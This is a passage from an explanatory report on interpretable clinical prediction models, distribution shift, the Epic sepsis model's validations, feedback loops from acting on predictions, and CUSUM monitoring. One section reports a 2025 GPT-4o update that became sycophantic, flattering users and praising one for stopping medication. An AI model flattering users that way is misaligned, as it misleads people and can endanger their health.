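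*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) discusses this as a problem of non-identifiability, meaning the data do not determine which set of graphs is right. Suppose the patients in a dataset who wheeze are exactly those who own an inhaler, and the two features together should add 0.4 to a patient's log-odds. The model could give wheezing 0.4 and the inhaler 0, or 0.2 each, or 0.9 and −0.5. All three versions make the same prediction for every patient, but the last makes inhalers look protective. Real features seldom overlap perfectly, but when they overlap a lot, quite different graphs can predict almost equally well. The review therefore urges caution in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

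Chang and colleagues also tested whether the graphs were accurate. They kept the features of real patients, generated artificial outcomes from known graphs, and measured how well each method recovered those graphs. Methods tended to do best on outcomes generated by the same kind of method. On the pneumonia data, a method that draws smooth curves predicted almost as well as the best method (AUC 0.852 against 0.853), but in at least one simulation its graphs were among the furthest from the true ones.

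In the most awkward result, methods based on decision trees drew a jump in the blood pressure curve at 225 and a drop at 175, even though the true curve was smooth. Those are two of the places where the real data had seemed to reveal doctors' treatment thresholds. The thresholds may well be real, but a dip in one graph is weak evidence for them. Records of who received which treatment would be much stronger evidence. Chang and colleagues still prefer the tree-based methods overall, because smooth curves miss real jumps such as the one at 332.

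### Whether people notice

In the largest test of whether transparency helps people catch mistakes, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same prediction, but only some saw how the model calculated it.

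The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the apartment's size, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see the $350,000 figure corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Transparency made people who saw no warning worse at correcting the model's mistake, but had no significant effect on those who saw one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the details of the model distracted people from the unusual apartment.

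The one clear benefit of transparency was that people who saw the two-feature model could predict its output better. But they followed its advice on ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw an opaque eight-feature model, even though everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model exactly.

Laypeople pricing apartments are very different from doctors reading risk graphs, but professionals have trouble too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists look for common problems in a model and surveyed another 197. They studied two tools: InterpretML, which fits additive models much like the one in the pneumonia study, and SHAP, which divides a black-box model's prediction into a contribution from each feature. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and often misused them, and few could accurately describe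 what the graphs showed. Three of the paper's authors, including Caruana, had helped create InterpretML, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

Most of the medical evidence comes from studies of explanations added to black-box models. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. The Hospitalist, a medical news magazine, reports that 226 clinicians saw an AI model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations were heat maps marking the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Some predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

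Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. Predictions from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations reduced that loss only to 9.1 points, and the improvement could easily be due to chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the problem was visible in the heat maps, which highlighted irrelevant details such as low bone density in patients over 80.

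The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller study that supports the same conclusion. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

These experiments test people who are using a model to make a decision. Finding faults is harder then than when studying the model beforehand with nothing else to do, as Caruana and colleagues did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading their own model's numbers and working out where it would fail, which they say would have been harder with a black box. Yet participants who could see the same numbers did worse at correcting the model's error than those who could not. A hospital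 should probably have somebody examine a readable model before release, and not count on busy doctors to do so at the bedside.

### Language models as readers

A language model can read hundreds of graphs without getting tired. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt and colleagues (2024) gave the graphs of additive models as text to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. It correctly identified the biggest jump in 27 of 31. They also asked it to look for surprising patterns in the pneumonia model's graph for creatinine. This demonstration is useful, but it does not measure how many faults a language model would miss or invent.

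Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, measured both. They used records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to train eight models, four to predict death and four to predict death or dependency. From these they made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk of a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had a sudden step in risk. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, examined each of the 32 models three times. It could request predictions for any imaginary patient but could not see inside the models.

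GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. All three failures involved the same copy, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A short program written for the task found all 24 flaws, but the people who wrote it knew what kinds of flaw to look for. GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds, so the study does not show how well it would detect a fault that nobody had thought of.

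GPT-6 Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the problems it reported, and 60% failed the check. Most of those were real features of the model but too small to count, while 15% of all 1,089 described something that Liu and Yang did not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra reported more problems in models without planted flaws (17.3 on average) than in models with them (10.0). A hospital that investigated every report would waste a lot of time, but when GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw, it nearly always listed that flaw first.

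Liu and Yang then tested whether the surprising patterns held in patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight clean models, but only 11% held in patients who had joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. Among the relationships that also passed a check on the training data, 33% held, about the same as for an ordinary statistical search (30%). This is one preprint about one disease, but it suggests that much of what looks odd in an accurate model is noise, and that a doctor who spots an odd pattern should check it on new data before trying to explain it.

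### Must a high-stakes model be readable?

Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She reasoned that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also argued that black boxes seldom predict much better than interpretable models when the data are tables of meaningful features. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) makes a similar case for intensive care, describing black boxes as hard to troubleshoot and explanations of them as insufficient.

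Liu and Yang's results support the claim that simple models can be as accurate as complex ones. Their models' AUCs ranged only from 0.789 to 0.794, and logistic regression did as well as any other model. The claim is much harder to defend for images and text, where nobody has a simple additive model that matches a large neural network.

Rudin argues in part that many different models usually fit the data about equally well, so at least one of them is probably readable. But having many such models is also why Chang and colleagues found conflicting graphs. People can learn reliably from a readable model what it will do with a patient, but much less reliably why patients live or die. Knowing what the model will do is often enough for a safety check, as it was with asthma.

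London, a philosopher, argued the opposite in the same year. Doctors used aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and many plausible medical theories have turned out to be wrong. He thought that carefully testing a system for a particular use matters more than being able to explain it. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021. They pointed out that a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output but not how the model used them, and that people tend to assume it used whatever they would have looked for themselves. They share Rudin's distrust of explanations but recommend thorough validation as the remedy.

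The obvious objection is that the pneumonia models passed their tests. *Stop comparing spells*, a recent defense of interpretability, adds that when black boxes are moved to a different population, they fail and nobody notices until the failure does harm. London's side answers the pneumonia case well by pointing out that nobody had validated those models for the decision to send patients home. A trial of that decision could have exposed the problem.

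But a trial can expose a fault like this only by letting some patients suffer from it, whereas a person who reads the asthma graph can find it before any patient is sent home. So it makes sense to read the model first and then run the trial. The trial is still necessary because reading cannot show whether doctors will make better decisions with the model. A slightly less accurate model could be better for patients if doctors understood it well enough to know when to overrule it.

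The choice may also be less stark than it was in 2019. GPT-6 Astra used only queries to write additive descriptions of the models, which explained 97.6% of the variation in their log-odds on average. The descriptions typically had about 128 terms, which is a lot to read, and they fitted the neural networks worst. Rudin's objection still applies to whatever a description leaves out.

### What reading can replace in monitoring

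Experts can find some faults by reading a model instead of waiting for the faults to show up in use. Without such a reading, a hospital might learn about the asthma rule only after enough patients with asthma had gone home and died for someone to notice. Reading the model can also help a hospital choose what to measure. A team that has seen the asthma graph knows to track patients with asthma separately, because an overall figure could hide their deaths.

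Reading the model cannot replace the measurements, because the graphs stay the same when the hospital changes. Suppose a laboratory starts reporting creatinine in micromoles per liter instead of milligrams per deciliter. A normal result of 1 becomes about 88, and the model treats a healthy patient as if their kidneys had failed, but the creatinine graph looks as sensible as before. The graphs also stay the same if a new treatment makes an old danger harmless, or if doctors begin to follow the model's advice and so change which patients they admit. People can learn of these changes only from the inputs, the outcomes or the staff.

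Reading the model becomes useful again after retraining. If a hospital retrains the model on newer patients and the asthma score moves close to zero, care for asthma may have changed. Part of the effect may also have merely shifted to wheezing, so the team would need to check the treatment records to find out.

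## Why does a system that passed its tests go wrong in use?

A system that passed its tests can go wrong because the world around it changes, because somebody changes the system, or because people act on its output and so change the outcomes it predicts. These causes need different fixes and are easy to confuse. A hospital that sees half as many deaths as its model predicted may have healthier patients, a broken data feed, or a treatment that works.

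### When the world changes

Let x stand for what a model knows about a patient, such as age, temperature and blood tests, and y for the outcome, such as whether the patient develops sepsis. The mix of patients and outcomes in any period is a probability distribution, P(x, y), and it splits into two factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

P(x) describes how common each kind of patient is, and P(y | x) is the risk for a patient with given inputs. P(y) is how common the outcome is, and P(x | y) describes what patients with or without the outcome look like. Researchers name a distribution shift after the factor that changes.

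In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an urban hospital that takes over rural medical practices and begins to admit different patients. Two patients with the same inputs still have the same risk, wherever they live, so a perfect model would be unaffected, but a real model is less accurate for kinds of patients that were rare in its training data. Suppose its predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average for patients under 80 and by 10 points for older ones. If the share of patients over 80 rises from 5% to 30%, the average error rises from 2.4 points to 4.4, although the model and the risks have not changed.

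In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. In a bad winter, more patients have pneumonia, but those who have it look much like last year's. Suppose a model is well calibrated at a hospital where 10% of patients have pneumonia, and a second hospital, where 5% do, begins to use it. At the second hospital, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has a true risk of about 10.6%. Multiplying the predicted odds by the ratio of the new odds of disease to the old (here 0.053 / 0.111) corrects the prediction exactly. The model still ranks patients as well as before, so the AUC doesn't change.

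In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so patients with the same inputs have a different risk than before. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of statins, which lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks. A model trained before doctors prescribed statins widely will overestimate the risk for many patients today. No one can work out the correction from the inputs alone, because the link between inputs and outcomes has changed.

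These definitions can overlap. The pneumonia example is a label shift, but it also changed P(y | x), because the risk for a patient with given inputs fell from 20% to 10.6%. The names are most useful for identifying what has stayed the same, since that determines which correction will work.

### The alert that Michigan switched off

The University of Michigan's hospital used the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses reported far too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off.

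Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, say the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before it, a patient with fever and fast breathing quite often had a bacterial infection. In April 2020, a patient with the same symptoms might well have had a virus. On this account, the alerts failed because of concept shift, although P(x) and probably P(y) had also changed.

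The evidence for that account is weaker than its frequent retelling suggests. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. From three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the daily share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Over the same period, the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634 as the hospitals cancelled planned operations.

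Empty beds explain some of the rise in the share of patients triggering alerts. If every patient who disappeared had been too well to trigger an alert, the 953 daily alerts from before the pandemic would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. But the number of daily alerts also rose by 43%, to 1,363, which cancelled operations cannot explain. The extra 410 alerts a day came either from sicker patients or from false alarms. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so we cannot tell which from their data.

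The hospital's decision looks sensible whether or not the model's accuracy had fallen. The nurses were short of time, and the steps that followed an alert assumed a bacterial infection, so even a correct alert could have prompted the wrong response. But the decision was about workload and usefulness, and nobody has published a measurement showing that the model became less accurate at Michigan that spring.

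### The Epic model in a new setting

The same model was already performing badly at Michigan before the pandemic. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They compared its scores with a definition of sepsis based on official criteria, and ignored scores from after sepsis began.

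The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the hospital's cut-off score of 6, the model flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. It also flagged 6,128 stays without sepsis, so its positive predictive value was 12%. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one who developed sepsis at any time during the stay. According to Healthcare Innovation, a trade magazine, they would have had to examine 109 to find one if they responded to every alert and looked for sepsis in the next four hours.

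A model with low sensitivity can still be useful if it catches the patients whom doctors miss. This one caught 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all patients with sepsis. Doctors did rather better without it, giving timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients it missed.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how each side defined sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect built a model to predict the sepsis that doctors recognized, at the time they recognized it. He attributed the disagreement to definitions and said Epic's analysis was not wrong.

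In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed how much a sepsis model's measured performance depends on when its scores are taken. Across 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, the AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only scores from before any sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture.

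In 85% of the stays with sepsis, those signs came before the patient met the criteria. A model that uses doctors' orders as inputs can therefore score well by detecting that a doctor is already worried, which is little help to the doctor. The model also has less information early in a stay, so some drop in AUC is natural. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic replied that other organizations had studied the same model under different working practices and found that patients did better.

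The validation of Epic's sepsis model did not show that the model got worse with time, though people often cite it as an example of this. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review otherwise careful about such distinctions, write that the model's performance declined substantially over time and that it identified only 7% of sepsis cases. The Michigan team measured a single period of less than eleven months, so it had no earlier figure from the same hospital for comparison. The 7% is the share of sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated in time and the model flagged.

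The case shows that a model can fail in a new setting from its first day. Epic had developed the model on data from three health systems that did not include Michigan. A hospital can find this kind of failure by testing the model locally before release, but it can't find a later decline that way.

A real decline looks more like the one Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) described in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. They trained seven models on one year of admissions to US veterans' hospitals and followed them for the next nine years. The models went on ranking patients about as well as before, but increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury. A yearly check of the AUC would have missed this because the AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients.

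### What later studies of the sepsis model found

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Hospitals train it on their own patients, which should help with differences between settings. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the second version through 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems while the first version ran in the background. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version for almost six months at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, without showing anyone the scores.

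| Study | Version | AUC | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | 0.65 to 0.84 | Range over four health systems |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 2 | 0.82 to 0.92 | Range over the same four |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 0.85 to 0.94 | Range over three definitions of sepsis |

The first row is the best evidence that performance depends on the setting. The researchers used one definition of sepsis everywhere, and the first version has the same coefficients in every hospital, but its AUC varied by almost 0.2. The second version performed better at every site, though results still differed a good deal between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital would have needed a cut-off of 14 and another a cut-off of 37.

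Dutta and colleagues found that changing only the definition of sepsis moved the AUC by 0.09, with the same model, patients and months, so figures from different studies should be compared with caution. The AUC also depended on which patients were included. Under the usual research definition, it was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure is raised by the two-thirds of visits in which the patient went home from the emergency department, since most of these patients were plainly not septic. The study found no drift, but six months is a short time to look for it.

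The new version still raises many false alarms. At 60% sensitivity, its positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, roughly twice that of the old version. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, reports an AUC of 0.86 when each patient counts once but 0.62 when every score counts, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Nurses receive the alerts one at a time, so the count of every score is probably closer to their experience.

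Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model in two county emergency departments and found it little better than random alerts (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). More than 100 organizations were still using that version in August 2025, by Epic's count.

### When somebody changes the system

When a hospital replaces version 1 of the sepsis model with version 2, its old settings may no longer be suitable. Michigan used a cut-off of 6 for version 1. At Mass General Brigham, version 2 with a cut-off of 9 flagged 19% of the visits without sepsis, so a cut-off of 6 would have flagged at least as many and probably more. Even though version 2 is the better model, using it with the old cut-off could easily have given staff more alerts than they could handle.

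The data that reach a model can also change while the model stays the same. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a routine update to a hospital's record software can unintentionally change the definition of a variable. The model was built for the old definition, so its output can be wrong for the actual patient.

A data fault can look exactly like a change in the world. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel. One month, the data show that many customers have nearly stopped listening. They may really have stopped, in which case more of them will cancel. Or a database may have failed to match customers with their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, while the customers are as happy as ever. The inputs look the same in both cases,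 but the first calls for re-examining the model and the second for repairing the database.

Researchers used a music service's real data and simulated faults to test what happens if an engineer guesses wrong about whether the customers have changed or the database is at fault. One common way to estimate a model's current performance without labels assumes that the customers have changed. When that was true, its estimate of a performance score that runs from 0 to 1 was off by only 0.01. When the database was at fault, the estimate was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that performance had not changed.

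Providers of language models change their own systems every few weeks, usually to improve them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. Users posted examples within days, including one in which the model congratulated somebody for stopping their medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began to restore the old version the next day.

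*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what went wrong with a model update. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check.

The update scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy, and it released the update based on the evaluation scores and trial results. The company later called this the wrong decision.

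The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem, because people tend to like flattery. A more flattering model will score higher on a test that measures approval, and training that rewards approval will favor it too. The testers' vague unease was the only signal that did not depend on pleasing users, and OpenAI had no rule for giving it any weight. The company later said it would treat behavior problems as reasons to stop a release, even when the evidence was a matter of judgment.

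In August 2025, the three bugs described earlier unintentionally lowered the quality of Claude's answers. The bugs were in the systems that served Anthropic's models, and the models' weights were intact. According to Anthropic's account, the company runs benchmarks and tries a change on a small group of servers before releasing it to everyone, but these checks did not help. One of the bugs occurred only with certain settings and batch sizes, so the same question could get a good answer on one attempt and a poor one on the next.

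That bug was in the step that picks the next word. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely words instead of sorting all the candidates. A fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, occasionally made this method drop the most likely word. Engineers had unknowingly hidden the fault in December 2024 with a workaround for a different problem, and they exposed it in August when they removed the workaround. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method, which is somewhat slower.

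The misrouting bug affected some users much more than others. The system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server as the first, so some people got one poor answer after another while most saw nothing wrong. Anthropic found that about 30% of the people using Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one request sent to the wrong kind of server. An average over all requests would have greatly understated the problem for the users it affected most.

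Two of the spring 2026 faults described earlier got through in a similar way, because the tests before release did not cover the conditions in which they appeared.

In all these incidents, users complained before the company's own tests had found the fault. This may partly be because faults that internal tests catch never become incidents. But users also try far more kinds of request than any test does.

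### When people act on the output

A model can also appear to fail because people act on its predictions and prevent the outcome it predicted. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 1,000 patients each have a 30% risk of death. It alerts doctors to any patient whose risk is above 20%, so they treat all 1,000, and the treatment halves the risk. The model predicted 300 deaths but 150 patients die, so by the usual measure of calibration it is wrong by a factor of two.

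The hospital now retrains the model on these records. Patients like these had a death rate of 15%, so the new version predicts 15%, which is below the threshold. The alert no longer fires, the doctors stop giving the treatment, and the risk goes back to 30%.

| Period | Predicted risk | Alert | Deaths in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | None | No | 300 |
| First version | 30% | Yes | 150 |
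| Retrained on the first version's patients | 15% | No | 300 |
| Retrained again | 30% | Yes | 150 |

The model's predictions then swing back and forth, and 150 more patients die in every period without the alert. Keeping records from before the model was used in the training data only delays the problem. After the first retraining, the model predicts 22.5% and the alert still fires. If doctors keep treating everyone, the prediction falls to 20% after the second period and to 18.75% after the third.

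Each retrained version would pass a held-out test because it correctly predicts deaths among patients who get the care in its records. The asthma rule came from the same confusion, which was in the data from the start, whereas here the model's success introduces it into the data.

Fosset and colleagues give the same warning for sepsis, where a useful alert could lead a retrained model to classify high-risk patients as low-risk. They recommend tracking patients' outcomes separately from the model's technical performance, because either can get worse without the other. In the example, calibration is off by a factor of two when the model is saving the most lives.

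### Predictions that make themselves true

Acting on a prediction can also hide a real fault. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients an 80% risk of dying after an operation, so the hospital judges them too ill to operate on. Without the operation, 90 of them die. The model looks accurate, and its AUC may improve, because the patients it ranked as high-risk died at a higher rate than predicted. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can harm patients and still discriminate well after release. They also argue that a model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after release may have changed nothing.

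Sometimes a prediction changes a patient's label without changing the patient's condition. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study counts a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert prompts doctors to do both, so a false alarm can become a recorded case of sepsis and make the model look more accurate than it is. The study found no significant difference in how much sepsis hospitals recorded after the new version arrived. That makes a large effect unlikely, but the alerts could still have changed which patients got the label without changing how many did.

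Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this kind of loop in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*. Doctors in the simulation trusted the model and sometimes recorded its mistaken predictions as the truth. The researchers then retrained the model on those records, and repeated updates amplified its errors instead of correcting them.

In the eye clinic example from the start of this report, the model flagged 80 patients with the disease and 90 without it. If the specialist wrongly accepted half of the 90 false flags, the clinic would record 125 true cases among the 170 flags, and to a monitor the positive predictive value would appear to rise from 47% to 74%. The 45 healthy people whose flags were accepted would also be labelled as ill in the next training set.

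Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) ran what is probably the largest simulation, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*. They used about 130,000 intensive-care admissions from hospitals in New York and Boston, with models that predicted death and kidney injury. They assumed that doctors acted on some of the predictions and that the treatment prevented some of the bad outcomes, and they altered the records to match.

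Models retrained just once on the altered records lost 9% to 39% in specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly leaves unflagged. A new model built after another was already in use lost 8% to 15%. When two models ran at the same time, each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%, because treating a patient for one risk also changes the other risk. No updating strategy worked well in every case.

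The mechanism is certain because it follows from arithmetic, but the size of its effect in real hospitals is much less certain. The simulations had to assume how often doctors follow a model and how well the treatment works, and few hospitals know either number. If doctors ignore most alerts, or the treatment does little, the loop is weak. The Epic figures suggest that ignoring alerts may be quite common, since an alert that is wrong seven times out of eight is easy to ignore.

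### Separating a bad prediction from a good treatment

The simplest remedy is to record the treatment. Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to log a model's use to keep the model viable. Such a log would include whether an alert fired, whether anyone saw it and what they did next. With treatment recorded, a model can learn separate risks for treated and untreated patients, and the alert can be based on the risk for untreated patients.

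This fails if everyone above the threshold gets the treatment, because no untreated patients are left to learn from. It can also mislead when some patients go untreated, because doctors don't choose them at random. Suppose that of the 1,000 patients, doctors leave the 200 mildest cases untreated. Their risk of death is 20%, so 40 die. The other 800 would have a risk of 32.5% without treatment, but treatment halves it, so 130 die, or about 16%. Comparing 20% with 16% suggests that treatment prevents fewer than one death in five, when it actually prevents half.

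Causal adjustment tries to correct this by comparing treated and untreated patients who were equally ill. This requires a record of how ill the patients were, including whatever the doctor noticed at the bedside, and both treated and untreated patients at each level of illness. In this example, no level has both, because doctors treated every severe case and no mild ones. Statistical software will often produce an estimate anyway by extrapolating from one group to the other. Researchers can test whether their result would hold if the groups differed in a plausible way that nobody recorded, but they can't rule out such a difference.

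A randomly chosen comparison group avoids both problems. The hospital withholds the alert from, say, 100 of the 1,000 patients and sees what happens to them. If no one treats these patients, about 30 will die instead of 15, so withholding the alert causes about 15 additional deaths. With only 100 patients, luck alone could put the observed death rate anywhere from about 21% to 39%, which is barely enough to show that the risk is still above the 20% threshold. A group of 50 would reduce the additional deaths to seven or eight, but it would be too small to show that the risk is still above the threshold.

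No ethics committee should let a hospital withhold a treatment known to halve deaths, but alerts seldom have such a proven benefit. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether Epic's second version saves lives, and they call for research on the question, even though hundreds of hospitals already use that version. When nobody knows whether an alert helps, withholding it from some patients carries no greater known risk than showing it for all of them. Doctors can still treat anyone they are worried about, so the patients without the alert receive ordinary care, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to have an alert.

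A hospital can also get some of this information without denying the alert to anyone who would otherwise get it. If it introduces the alert one ward at a time, in random order, the wards still waiting serve as the comparison. Or it can compare patients just below the threshold with patients just above it. Someone with a predicted risk of 19% is nearly as ill as someone with 21%, so a sudden drop in deaths at 20% is probably due to the alert. The hospital learns little from that drop about patients at 60%, whose doctors may not have needed an alert.

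The best time to measure a baseline is before release. Dutta and colleagues ran their model silently, so its alerts could not have affected anyone's treatment or label. Finlayson and colleagues recommend doing this whenever a model moves to a new clinical setting. The baseline goes out of date as patients and treatments change, and renewing it means hiding the scores again. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions of the Epic model silently, side by side, but could not because the hospitals already depended on them for patient care.

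## How is a fall in accuracy detected?

An operator who learns the true answers can count a model's errors and raise an alarm when there are too many. If the answers arrive late or not at all, the operator has to judge accuracy from the inputs, the model's outputs, or a sample of cases that experts have checked. These substitutes all rest on assumptions, and most fail without any visible sign when an assumption is false.

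### When labels arrive

The eye clinic described earlier judges each month's figure separately. This catches a sudden drop, but a model that gets slightly worse and stays that way may never have a month bad enough to cross the threshold. Factories had the same problem with machines that slowly went out of adjustment. Since the 1920s, engineers had plotted measurements on control charts, with limits that chance alone would seldom cross. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which carries evidence forward from one item to the next.

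Suppose a model is normally wrong in 10% of cases, and its operator considers a 15% error rate harmful. For each labelled case, the operator divides the probability of the result at a 15% error rate by its probability at 10%, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running sum.

- An error adds ln(0.15 / 0.10) = 0.405.
- A correct answer subtracts 0.057, because ln(0.85 / 0.90) = −0.057.
- If the sum falls below zero, the operator resets it to zero.
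- If the sum reaches 4, the alarm sounds.

One error lifts the sum from zero to 0.405, and seven correct answers in a row bring it almost back. At the normal error rate, the sum changes by about −0.011 per case on average (0.10 × 0.405 − 0.90 × 0.057), so it keeps returning to zero. At a 15% error rate, it grows by about 0.012 per case and would reach the alarm threshold of 4 after very roughly 330 labelled cases (4 / 0.012). A closer approximation, which allows for the reset, gives about 260.

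The operator also has to wait for the labels. In the music streaming example from Leest and colleagues, the operator learns only after 37 days whether a customer has cancelled. At 20 cases a day, 260 cases take 13 days, so the alarm would sound about 50 days after the model got worse. By then the model would have handled 1,000 cases and made about 50 more errors than usual.

This chart works best for the change it was designed for. If the error rate rose to 20%, the alarm would sound after about 100 cases. A rise to 12% would take around 900 cases to detect, because at that rate the sum still tends to fall and reaches 4 only after an unusual run of errors. An operator who cares about small changes needs a chart with a lower harmful level and must allow more cases for detection.

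### Delay and false alarms

A lower threshold detects a fall in accuracy sooner but gives more false alarms. The same approximation gives these averages:

| Alarm threshold | Cases until the alarm after a rise to 15% | Cases between false alarms at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 180 | 1,700 |
| 4 | 260 | 5,300 |
| 5 | 340 | 15,000 |

Each extra point on the threshold adds about 80 cases to the delay and roughly triples the time between false alarms. The longer delay is usually worth accepting, unless each error does a lot of harm. At 20 cases a day, a threshold of 4 means a false alarm about every nine months. An operator who runs 50 such charts, one for each hospital ward or customer group, can expect a false alarm about every five days.

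Repeating an ordinary significance test makes false alarms more likely. An operator who runs a test at the 5% level once has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Running it on each month's new data raises the chance of at least one false alarm in a year to 46%. Testing all the data so far after each new batch is a little better, with a false alarm in about 19% of cases after ten tests, but a false alarm is eventually certain if the testing never stops.

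Sequential tests account for repeated checks. The best-known one, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, uses the same running sum as the CUSUM but without the reset. If the true error rate is 10%, the chance that this sum ever reaches 3 is at most 5%, no matter how often the operator checks it.

Wald's test suits a trial with a definite start but is awkward for a model that may work well for years before it gets worse. After 1,000 normal cases, the sum would be around −11. If the error rate then rose to 15%, the sum would need another 900 cases just to get back to zero. The CUSUM's reset prevents this delay but removes the lifetime guarantee. A CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm, so its operator chooses how far apart false alarms should be on average.

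### Why a shift in inputs is weak evidence

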